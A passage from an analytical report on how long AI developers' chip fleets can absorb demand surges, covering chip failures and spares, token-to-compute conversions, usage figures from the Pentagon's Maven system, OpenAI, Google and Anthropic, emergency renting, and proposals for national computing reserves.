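A stock of 2,000 spares then lasts 81 days. If technicians can repair half of the failed chips, the net loss falls to 12.3 chips a day and the spares last 162 days. Epoch AI derives an average price of about $25,000 for an H100 or H200 from Nvidia's sales figures, so 2,000 spares would cost around $50 million.

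The 162-day estimate is based on repairs taking no time. If each repair takes 30 days, no repaired chips come back in the first month, and the spares last about 132 days. Repairs may also depend on the manufacturer. If the event that stopped deliveries of new chips also closed the repair centre, the spares would last only 81 days.

Once the spares run out, the fleet shrinks slowly. After two years without replacements, a developer losing 9% a year would still have about 83,000 of its 100,000 chips. Spares therefore matter more to a developer that has no headroom or runs very large training jobs than to one with a comfortable margin.

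A broken chip can also put working chips out of use. If every failure stops a server of eight chips for a day, 24.7 failures a day keep about 200 chips idle at any time, or 0.2% of the fleet. Many Blackwell systems join 72 chips in one rack. If every failure stopped a whole rack for a day, nearly 1,800 chips would be idle, almost as many as the developer has spare. Operators can often keep part of a rack running, so this is close to the worst case. The speed of repairs may therefore matter as much as the number of spare chips, and a developer also needs spare cables, memory and power supplies.

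### How long a chip stays useful

Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years. Most chips probably leave service because their owners decide to replace them, since failures alone would not explain such a short life. If 9% of chips failed each year at every age and nobody repaired them, more than half would still work after seven years.

In accounting, the "useful life" of equipment is the period over which a company spreads its cost. A $25,000 chip adds $4,167 to annual expenses over six years, or $8,333 over three. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by using periods too long for chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every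 two or three years.

If Burry is right, the companies' reported profits are too high, but their chips won't fail any sooner. An owner retires a working chip when something else would earn more from the same power and space. A GB200 gives about 76% more computing per megawatt than an H100, so an owner with little power and plenty of new chips has a strong reason to replace old ones early, but that reason disappears when new chips are scarce.

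The shortage of 2026 has so far supported longer estimates of chip life. In March, Dylan Patel, who founded the research company SemiAnalysis, argued in a podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects smarter models to earn more from the same chip, reported that by July hourly rental prices had risen more than 40% from their February low. Rents for the six-year-old A100 have also risen. But all of this evidence comes from a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, old chips could lose their value quickly, and Burry's shorter estimates would look more reasonable.

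The dispute over useful life matters less for endurance at first, because most chips are young. If a fleet had tripled every year, every chip stopped at exactly three years old, and deliveries ended today, the fleet would lose about 8% of today's chips in the first year, 23% in the second and 69% in the third. A planner preparing for a few months without deliveries can therefore mostly ignore useful life. Over three years it would matter, but owners would have every reason to keep old chips running, so failure rates would be a better guide than the useful life assumed in the accounts.

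A developer can lose rented chips on the day the contract ends, even if they would work for years longer, so it should list contract expiry dates alongside expected failures.

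## How fast a surge uses compute

Developers see a surge as extra customer requests or extra training runs, but the endurance formula uses demand measured in H100e. The conversion takes only multiplication and division, but the inputs are harder to find because companies and governments rarely disclose how large their models are or how close their chips come to full speed.

### From tokens to chips

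For serving a model, the calculation is:

H100e needed = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (peak speed of an H100 × share of peak achieved)

A language model is made of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. To process one token, a chip does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. An H100 chip's peak speed is nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

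A developer that serves a million tokens a second with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 500 H100e. Each token needs 200 billion operations, and an H100 running at 20% of its peak performs almost 400 trillion operations a second, enough for about 2,000 tokens.

The share of peak is often this low because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. It can process all the tokens of a question together after reading the parameters once, but it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters again for each token. Operators can raise the share by answering many users at once, since the chip can then use each reading for all of them.

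A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an operator would probably spread the model over 16 of them. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, those 16 chips can do the arithmetic for almost 160,000 tokens a second at peak speed. When they serve a single user, the chips' memory is fast enough for only about 540 tokens a second, roughly 300 times fewer.

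A conversion rate also goes out of date quickly. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated from Google's 2025 results that the company got 4.5 times as many tokens from each chip-hour as before. Microsoft had reported a gain of 90% a year earlier. A Google planner using the old rate would have ordered more than four times as many chips as the company needed.

### From training runs to days

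For training, the planner divides the total computation by the speed of the fleet:

days = total operations ÷ (H100e × peak speed × share of peak × 86,400 seconds)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 20 days on 100,000 H100e running at 30% of their 8-bit peak. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed used earlier for the same run, it takes 29 days. That speed is 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak but 40% of its 16-bit peak, and much training uses 16-bit arithmetic. Applying a percentage measured against one peak to the other makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

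Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as serving, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would reach 10²⁶ training operations after about 170 trillion tokens.

At 30% of peak, the run needs about 47 million H100e-hours, however many chips share the work. Doubling the fleet would in theory halve the time to 10 days, but larger fleets tend to reach a smaller share of peak because their chips spend more time exchanging results. If engineers have to restart the run halfway through, they lose about 23 million H100e-hours.

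The serving formula also applies to part of modern training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Writing these answers is subject to the same memory limits as serving customers, so a planner should estimate this stage separately, using a lower share of peak throughput than for the rest of training.

The two formulas also let a planner compare training with serving. Instead of training, the 100,000 H100e in the example could serve about 12 billion tokens a minute at 20% of peak.

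### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is software that American commanders use to find and select targets. It combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports on one map, and language models help staff search and summarise them. The armed forces used it to strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, and officials then released several measures of how much its use had grown.

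In a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that "daily AI data consumption" had risen eightfold and the number of users fourfold. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that Stanley gave a figure of 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows" at a conference. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, with little human input.) In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson gave the highest figures, saying that daily use had reached about 20 billion tokens at one point and that peak daily use had risen by 4,425%.

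A 4,425% rise is to about 45 times the earlier level, far more than eightfold, so the two figures probably measure different things. Stanley did not define "data consumption", which may include the video and images that Maven's older object-recognition models analyse. The eightfold rise may also describe ordinary days, while the spokesperson compared two peak days. If both token figures count tokens the same way, the earlier peak was only about 440 million tokens, and a single large job, such as summarising an archive of reports, could have multiplied it.

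The same spokesperson said that use had grown by 89% from one month to the next on classified networks and by 38% on unclassified ones. Even the number of users is uncertain. In May, Stanley put it at over 50,000, after the fourfold rise. But Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that another official said in September that it had been about 50,000 in January, before the war, and had since passed 100,000. Stanley may have been counting from an earlier date or including only active users.

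The 20 billion tokens are more useful for sizing a fleet than any of the percentages, because they can be converted into a number of chips. Spread over 24 hours, 20 billion tokens is about 231,000 a second. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token and the chips ran at 20% of peak, Maven needed about 120 H100e on its busiest day. (Breaking Defense mistakenly describes tokens as individual mathematical operations. One H100 could do 20 billion of those in a hundred-thousandth of a second.)

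Neither assumption comes from the Pentagon, so it is worth seeing how much they matter:

| Parameters used per token | 5% of peak | 20% of peak | 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 140 H100e | 35 H100e | 18 H100e |
| 100 billion | 470 H100e | 120 H100e | 60 H100e |
| 300 billion | 1,400 H100e | 350 H100e | 180 H100e |
| 1 trillion | 4,700 H100e | 1,200 H100e | 590 H100e |

These are averages over the day, and commanders do not spread their questions evenly. If a tenth of the day's tokens came in one hour, that hour would require 2.4 times the average compute, or about 280 H100e in the central case. Holding the model in memory also requires a minimum number of chips. If Maven ran the trillion-parameter model described earlier at ten separate sites, with two copies at each in case one failed, it would need 320 H100s even when nobody was using them. The table also leaves out the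 models that analyze drone video, whose work may not appear in token counts.

Anthropic supplied Maven's language models during the war. By September, Maven had been running on other companies' models for months, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A conversion rate measured for Maven in March may therefore be wrong by the autumn.

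### Why so few chips could be hard to find

Even the largest number in the table, 4,700 H100e, is less than 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Yet Stanley called compute a bottleneck, and told the conference that the greatest fear had shifted from the enemy to whether the Pentagon could keep up with its own users' demand.

World supply cannot explain that fear. The Pentagon needs chips at sites and on networks cleared for classified data. James Mazol, a senior research official, explained in Harper's report that the Pentagon cannot train a model on such data in a commercial data centre. According to Stanley's statement, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, so some of the nearest commercial chips were at risk just as demand rose.

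Approved models were scarce too. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, and Maven depended on Anthropic, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A Pentagon official quoted there said connecting another company's model to such networks takes a lot of work. When only one model is approved, extra chips help only if they can run that model.

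No official has said that Maven ran short during the war, and the figures do not show how many secure chips it had. But a small secure fleet with 25% headroom would be full in about 11 days if demand grew by 89% in a month.

The Pentagon plans to build secure data centres of three sizes. The smallest are portable units of up to one megawatt. In theory, one such unit could run about 690 H100s, more than Maven would need in its busiest hour, according to the central estimate. The larger sites, of 10 and 100 megawatts or more, would mostly be for fine-tuning and training models, which take far more computing.

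### Checking OpenAI's figures

Maven's peak day was small by commercial standards. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access its models. At that rate, it handled as many tokens in 80 seconds as Maven did on its busiest day.

OpenAI's token demand probably rose about 2.5-fold in less than six months, from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to roughly 15 billion in March. OpenAI (2025) gave the October figure, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded Sam Altman giving the same number on stage, along with 200 million a minute for 2023. Broadband Breakfast, which reported the March figure, put October demand at about 6 million a minute, implying a 2,500-fold rise. The 6 million figure is almost certainly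 a slip, because it would mean that demand had fallen from 200 million a minute while the number of developers doubled. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* gives a third figure of 8 billion.

Each version gives a different growth rate, and so a different endurance for a developer with 25% headroom, 9% attrition, no new chips and no efficiency gains:

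| October 2025 figure | Rise by end of March | Same pace for a year | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion (OpenAI) | 2.5-fold | 6.7-fold | 41 days |
| 8 billion (Constellation Research) | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold | 58 days |
| 6 million (Broadband Breakfast) | 2,500-fold | 11 million-fold | 5 days |

The absurd yearly rate in the last row makes that error easy to catch. The 8 billion figure is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. A planner who relied on it would overestimate by 17 days how long the fleet would last.

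At the rate used for Maven, 15 billion tokens a minute would need about 126,000 H100e, or 7% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The other chips served ChatGPT, trained models, ran experiments or were kept free for peaks in demand. OpenAI's models may also need more compute per token than this rate assumes, so the 7% is not a reliable guide to how OpenAI divides its chips.

### Steady growth and sudden launches

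Google's figures form a longer series. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that direct API use of Google's models was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, collected the figures for the next four quarters, through the third quarter of 2026: over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion. Use rose by roughly 40% to 60% every quarter, which is steady enough for Google to order chips in advance.

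Google still did not have enough compute in July, when Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it was "supply constrained". Its token counts may therefore understate demand.

Use jumps more sharply when a new model is released. In the first week after Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, developers' use grew 3.5 times as fast as it had for Gemini 3, despite limited capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and had processed 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That is an average of 4.3 billion tokens a minute, which would take about 37,000 H100e at the Maven rate.

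Google may have needed fewer than 37,000 extra H100e, because some customers will have switched from its older models, freeing the chips that had been serving them. But the average includes the first days after launch, when fewer people had started using Neon, so daily use in early December was probably higher than the average.

The table below compares these loads, assuming 100 billion parameters per token and 20% of peak for each. It includes China, where use had passed 140 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, according to *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026).

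| Load | Tokens a day | H100e needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's agentic workflows | 894 million | 5 |
| Maven's busiest day | 20 billion | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, first 16 days | 6.3 trillion | 37,000 |
| OpenAI's API, March 2026 | 22 trillion | 126,000 |
| Google's API, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 270,000 |
| All of China, July 2026 | 140 trillion | 820,000 |

The actual numbers could easily be several times higher or lower, because many of these tokens go through models much smaller or larger than the one assumed.

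### What a surge looked like at Anthropic

Anthropic's growth in early 2026 disrupted its services. Alderson, a software engineer who blogs about AI, noted in March that the company's status page showed 98.92% uptime for its chat service over 30 days, which means almost eight hours of disruption. Claude Code had 99.68% uptime, or a little over two hours of disruption. Anthropic staff blamed growth that was "genuinely hard to forecast".

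Besides tightening customers' peak-hour allowances, Anthropic set Opus 4.6 to think less by default, which reduces the tokens in each answer. It also temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code. Removing a little-used model can free a larger share of computing than its share of tokens, because each model occupies memory on its own set of chips. In April, Claude Code users again reported reaching their limits sooner than expected, and the company said relieving the shortage was a top priority, according to Broadband Breakfast.

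Alderson considered whether this was a one-off caused by people switching from ChatGPT to Claude, but thought it more likely that the whole industry was short of chips. Alibaba's cloud business in China had said the previous November that it could not install servers as fast as demand was growing. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a wave of new customers raises demand once before it levels off, whereas growth in each customer's use can continue for much longer.

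### Agents and the number of users

The number of users roughly limits demand for a chatbot, because people can type and read only so much in a day. That limit is much weaker for agents, which call a model repeatedly for a single task, and one person can start several and leave them running overnight. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told a conference in April that demand "is limited by how many bots we decide to spin", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast.

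A question and answer with a chatbot can take several hundred tokens. An agent that works through 50 steps and rereads 20,000 tokens of instructions and earlier results at each step processes a million tokens for one task, about as many as 2,000 such exchanges. Compute rises less than the token count because a developer can store the results of processing repeated text and reuse them. But if a user starts five of these tasks instead of one, that user's demand rises fivefold with no change in the number of users.

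Maven's busiest day fits this pattern. Maven used 20 billion tokens that day, or 400,000 for each of its 50,000 users. A heavy user of a paid coding tool may use 250,000 in a day, according to Breaking Defense. Most account holders were probably not active that day, so the average per active user was probably higher still. People asking questions one at a time are very unlikely to have used so many. At Google, API tokens rose more than fourfold in a year when the number of people using the Gemini app rose by 54%, although the two products have different customers.

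Each user of an agent may need far more computing than a chatbot user, but growth in the number of users can still drive a surge while the product is spreading. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users in March 2026, five times as many as three months earlier, and OpenAI said its use was growing by more than 70% a month. Fivefold growth in three months is 71% a month, so new users could account for nearly all of the increase. If Codex had run on its own pool of chips with 25% headroom, this growth would have filled the pool in less than two weeks.

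A developer should therefore forecast the number of users, the tasks each user starts and the tokens per task separately, then multiply them. Tasks per user and tokens per task can also fall quickly without any loss of users, because an employer can halve its agents' budget in an afternoon. By July 2026, some employers that had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible were cutting back because costs had risen faster than productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

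## Freeing, renting and reserving capacity

A developer whose fleet is too small for a surge can take chips from less urgent work, rent chips from other companies, or use machines that someone agreed in advance to give up. Chips doing less urgent work are AI's closest equivalent to an oil reserve. They are useful in normal times, and the developer can switch them to the surge much faster than it can install new ones.

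### Taking chips from other work

In principle, most of Anthropic's computing could serve as such a reserve. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up to 7% to free users, and at most 27% to paying customers. If spending is a fair guide to chips, the endurance formula shows how long the same fleet could support fourfold yearly growth in the remaining work:

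| Work that Anthropic stops | Headroom | Endurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 days |
| Half of training, research and internal use | 1.50 | 99 days |
| All training, research and internal use | 2.96 | 268 days |
| All of that and free access | 3.76 | 327 days |

The table is probably too optimistic, even though it assumes 9% attrition, no deliveries and no efficiency gains. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. Unmet demand would therefore take up some of the freed chips immediately. Some internal use is also hard to stop, because engineers need Claude to maintain the software that serves customers.

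Pausing a training run is quick. Engineers save the run at regular intervals, so they lose only the work since the last save and can resume weeks later. A pause does more harm if it delays the next model. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and thezvi attributes this partly to a period when Claude compared less well with rival models. Price cuts and discounts also slowed growth, taking about $600 million off revenue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

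A developer that wants to protect its income would limit paying customers last, because limiting them reduces revenue immediately. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar of computing it spent on serving paying customers. Cutting the computing used for research loses no revenue in the same quarter, and cutting free use loses only the users who would have become customers.

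Usage limits are easy to reverse. Anthropic ended its peak-hour restrictions for individual Claude Code subscribers in May, when it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. It also doubled their five-hour allowances, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Limits can also annoy customers. In 2025, some businesses that used Claude through Amazon's cloud complained of frequent error messages and suspected that Amazon was short of servers or was saving them for larger clients. Amazon denied that it had a shortage and said the limits gave everyone fair access, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*.

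A developer can also keep answering every request but use a smaller model for some of them. Suppose it moves half its tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token to one that uses 30 billion. If both models run at the same share of the chips' peak speed, the developer needs 35% less computing. The saving shrinks if the smaller model makes mistakes and people ask again.

A newer model is sometimes cheaper to run. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while preserving the company's margins. If Anthropic's computing cost per task also fell by 40%, the chips that served Opus 5 could handle 67% more tasks with Opus 5.5, and moving customers to the new model would free capacity without lowering quality.

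### OpenAI closes Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. The Sora app, released six months earlier, had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. But by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT, according to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026). The company mentioned growing demand for compute in a statement to Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026), but it was also trying to narrow its focus and reduce its losses.

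How much computing OpenAI freed by shutting down Sora depends on which cost estimate is right. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put Sora's running costs at about $1 million a day, and The Human2AI's *OpenAI shuts down Sora* (2026) at about $15 million. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, a typical price for a long contract in 2025, the lower figure would pay for about 29,000 H100e, or 1.7% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, and the higher figure for 431,000, or a quarter of the fleet.

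The lower figure is more believable. The Human2AI also estimates that a ten-second clip cost $1.30 to make and that Sora had fewer than 500,000 active users by the end. The average user would have had to make more than 23 clips a day for costs to reach $15 million, compared with about one and a half for $1 million.

If OpenAI's demand was growing fourfold a year, freeing 1.7% of a full fleet would have covered about four days of growth. Freeing a quarter of the fleet would have covered 70 days. Closing one unpopular product therefore probably did little to extend how long OpenAI's compute would last, although the chips may have been valuable to a particular research team.

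The closure was also slow. OpenAI gave app users until 26 April and software developers until 24 September, six months after the announcement. Companies that build products on a service need time to replace it, so an AI developer facing a surge of a few weeks would do better to limit new use than to close the service.

OpenAI also gave up a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. At $1 million a day, the investment would have covered the cost of running Sora for almost three years, though OpenAI would have had to give Disney shares in return.

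### The pool outside the leading developers

A developer that has freed all the computing capacity it can may look for chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Their fleets total about 6.15 million H100e, which leaves roughly 6 to 10 million elsewhere, depending on how quickly new chips entered service.

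Those chips were already in use. According to Epoch AI, they were probably used by smaller AI companies and people running freely downloadable models, and for robotics, biology, and recommending posts and advertisements. Cloud companies have also committed much of this capacity to other customers in long contracts. To use that committed capacity, a surging developer has to wait for a contract to end or pay the customer to give it up.

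Even chips that no one has reserved may not suit the developer. Software written for Nvidia chips does not run on Google's TPUs without further engineering, and a large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can rent from more suppliers than a developer that depends on one type. But its customers in finance, health care and government increasingly want their data to stay in their own region, so spare chips on another continent cannot serve them.

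A planner can apply these restrictions in turn. Suppose there are 10 million H100e outside the leading developers and contracts tie up 80% of them. If the developer's software runs on 70% of the remainder, and half of those are at sites that are large and secure enough, it can use 700,000, or 7% of the total. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody publishes the real ones.

For one developer, 700,000 H100e would still be a lot. Added to Anthropic's 1.19 million at the end of 2025, they would last 114 days at fourfold growth. If all five leading developers shared them, their combined fleet would grow by only 11%, enough for 27 days. The developers may well need chips at the same time, because a halt in chip production would affect them all and new uses for agents tend to raise demand across the industry. Counting the whole pool as one developer's reserve would therefore be a mistake.

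Colossus 1 was a favourable case. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had already moved its own training to a newer site, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic could expect the chips within a month. The chips equalled less than a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 52 days of growth at fourfold a year.

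### What emergency renting costs

Getting compute quickly is expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Counting only Colossus 1's chips, that is about $6 per H100e-hour, four times the price of a typical long contract in 2025. The actual hourly price was lower because the deal also included chips at the second site.

Anthropic normally books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded those bookings, and the company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from the company's filing that this was about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill for the quarter. Computing costs were 58% of revenue, up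 from 48% the quarter before.

Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term computing for its $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million profit in the previous quarter. It said such computing cost "significantly more" than long-term capacity but gave no price. A 13% premium on the $5.0 billion would account for the whole loss, but so would a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge and stock-based pay, operating profit rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, so the short-term computing made growth less profitable without wiping out the profit.

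Anthropic could have afforded to rent more capacity. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, according to Nolan, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the next 12 months. The supply of suitable chips was probably a tighter limit than money, though a smaller developer could easily run out of money first.

The greater financial risk is that the bills continue after the surge ends. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of Anthropic's planned computing spending either could not be cancelled or would be owed whether or not it used the chips, figures that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* repeats. The enlarged SpaceX deal is more flexible. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, but from early 2027 it can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times'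 *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. It would still owe about $9.3 billion for those 90 days, though it could keep using the chips.

A developer can compare these costs with the cost of keeping its own chips idle. Holding 100,000 H100e in reserve for a year at $1.45 an hour costs $1.27 billion. Renting the same number in an emergency at $4.50 an hour, the price implied by Google's contract with SpaceX, costs $10.8 million a day. Renting is cheaper unless surges total more than about 118 days a year.

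That comparison holds only if the developer can rent chips for only the days it needs. SpaceX did not offer Anthropic a 90-day rental at the start, and a supply crisis could leave no chips to rent at any price. A small idle reserve could therefore make sense for a service that must never stop, while renting suits work that can wait a few weeks.

### The COVID-19 consortium and the blueprint that followed

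Governments have also considered how to find computing capacity in an emergency. In March 2020, American agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers time on supercomputers. It set up a way to review proposals within a week, using an existing National Science Foundation system. By October 2021 it had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects, including studies of the virus's structure and possible drugs.

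The consortium's machines could perform over 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion operations a second. Supercomputer operators usually count high-precision 64-bit operations, and an H100 can do up to 67 trillion of those a second. About 9,000 H100s, or roughly 0.5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, would match the whole consortium.

The consortium had no spare machines, so its members took computing time from other scientists, whose projects had to wait. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, acknowledged this in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) and proposed a permanent reserve that would do less damage to other research.

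Under the plan, an agency would buy about 20% more computing than it needed and use the extra for its ordinary work. In an emergency, it would hand over a much larger share of its machines. Suppose it needs 100 machines and buys 120. If an emergency takes 50, its own researchers still have 70, compared with 50 if it had bought only 100.

The council estimated that a programme office and a shared software platform would each cost $2 million a year, on top of the cost of the machines. The office would decide in advance what counts as an emergency and hold at least one exercise a year. In its response to the council's consultation, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise said providers should not be able to refuse once the reserve had a use for their machines. It also warned that the emergency might put some of them out of action.

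In August 2024, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the government, brought together 20 experts to discuss how the reserve would work. They considered a spill of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, first one week and then six months after it began. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, found that participants had not settled what kinds of crisis the reserve was for. Many agencies would also need new legal authority before they could lend their machines. The experts talked through the scenarios without moving any work between computers, so the exercise did not measure how fast the reserve could respond.

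### Stockpiles and priority contracts

In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute" for the government, meaning a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators. Lehane (2026) compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, though he acknowledged differences. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run an OpenAI model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer. OpenAI sells models to the government and would benefit from such a supply, but the wartime surge in the Pentagon's Maven system independently supports the argument that secure computing has to be in place before a crisis.

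The comparison with oil is weakest on storage because a stored chip, unlike a barrel of oil, becomes outdated as newer chips improve. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, a stockpile that cost $1 billion would, after three years, hold only as much computing as $455 million could then buy. Running the chips in the meantime recovers some of that value, so Lehane's term "ready supply" need not mean idle chips.

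Katherine Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, raised a second objection in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*. Carroll (2026) argued that a government stockpile of chips inside classified data centres would compete with commercial buyers during a shortage and drive up prices. The effect would depend on the stockpile's size. Chip makers sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, so buying 100,000 would have taken less than 1% of that year's supply. A reserve of several million, large enough to train leading models in a long war, would seriously affect the market.

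Carroll's alternative is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and in return can compete for its peacetime business. The planes carry passengers until the military calls for them. Data-centre companies could sign similar contracts, which would give the Pentagon priority in emergencies on chips that customers use the rest of the time. The chips' owners would replace them as they aged.

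The obstacle is that rules keep classified work out of commercial data centres, which may employ foreign nationals. Carroll proposes allowing classified work on commercial chips in an emergency, with software to control access and erase the data afterwards. She accepts that such software can fail but thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military could then retrain a model in days instead of weeks. In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed securing and certifying commercial sites in peacetime as a "Strategic Compute Reserve". This should be safer than relaxing the rules during a crisis, but someone would have to pay to prepare sites the military may never use.

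Priority contracts also add no computing capacity. If the Pentagon took 10% of a developer's busy fleet, the developer would have to shed 10% of its own work immediately, and its endurance would be zero until it did. A war over Taiwan could prompt such a demand just as chip deliveries stopped. When planning for that scenario, a developer should therefore subtract any chips it has promised to the government and ask whether the owners of its rented chips have made similar promises.

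The Pentagon is building its own secure data centres under its AI Arsenal plan. Stanley told Congress that it was also working with companies to use existing capacity, because new sites take three to five years. Its 2027 budget request includes nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project. The White House has approved another $9 billion for intelligence agencies, according to a headline cited in Lehane's letter.

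The general-purpose reserve of 2021 has advanced much less. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes a pilot office whose members include the Defense and Energy departments. The latest activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025. The compute version of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet was still a proposal in August 2026. If adopted, these plans would serve agencies and emergency researchers, so a private developer with too many customers would still depend on its own compute and the rental market.

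## Resupply when the chip supply chain is cut

Renting chips or freeing them from other work only moves existing chips around. If a factory that makes AI chips stops, developers have to rely on what the supply chain already holds until production restarts. Whether that is enough depends on how long the factory takes to recover and how long the existing supply lasts. David Simchi-Levi, an engineering professor at MIT, and his colleagues measured both times for the car maker Ford.

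### Six weeks of stock and a ten-week repair

Time to recover is how long a stopped supplier needs to return to full output. Time to survive is how long the supply chain can meet demand without that supplier. If recovery takes longer, customers go short for the difference:

gap = time to recover − time to survive

Suppose a factory has a six-week supply of an industrial gas, and its only supplier needs ten weeks to repair a broken plant. The factory runs for six weeks and then stands idle for four.

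If a second supplier can provide a quarter of the gas, the factory takes only three quarters of its usual amount from storage, so the stock lasts eight weeks and the gap falls to two weeks. If the factory can also recycle 15% of its gas, the stock lasts ten weeks and the gap disappears.

The factory could also slow down. At 60% of normal speed, six weeks of gas lasts for the whole repair. The factory loses four weeks' worth of output, the same as if it ran at full speed and then stopped, but it can keep making its most profitable products throughout, so the customers for those might not notice a shortage.

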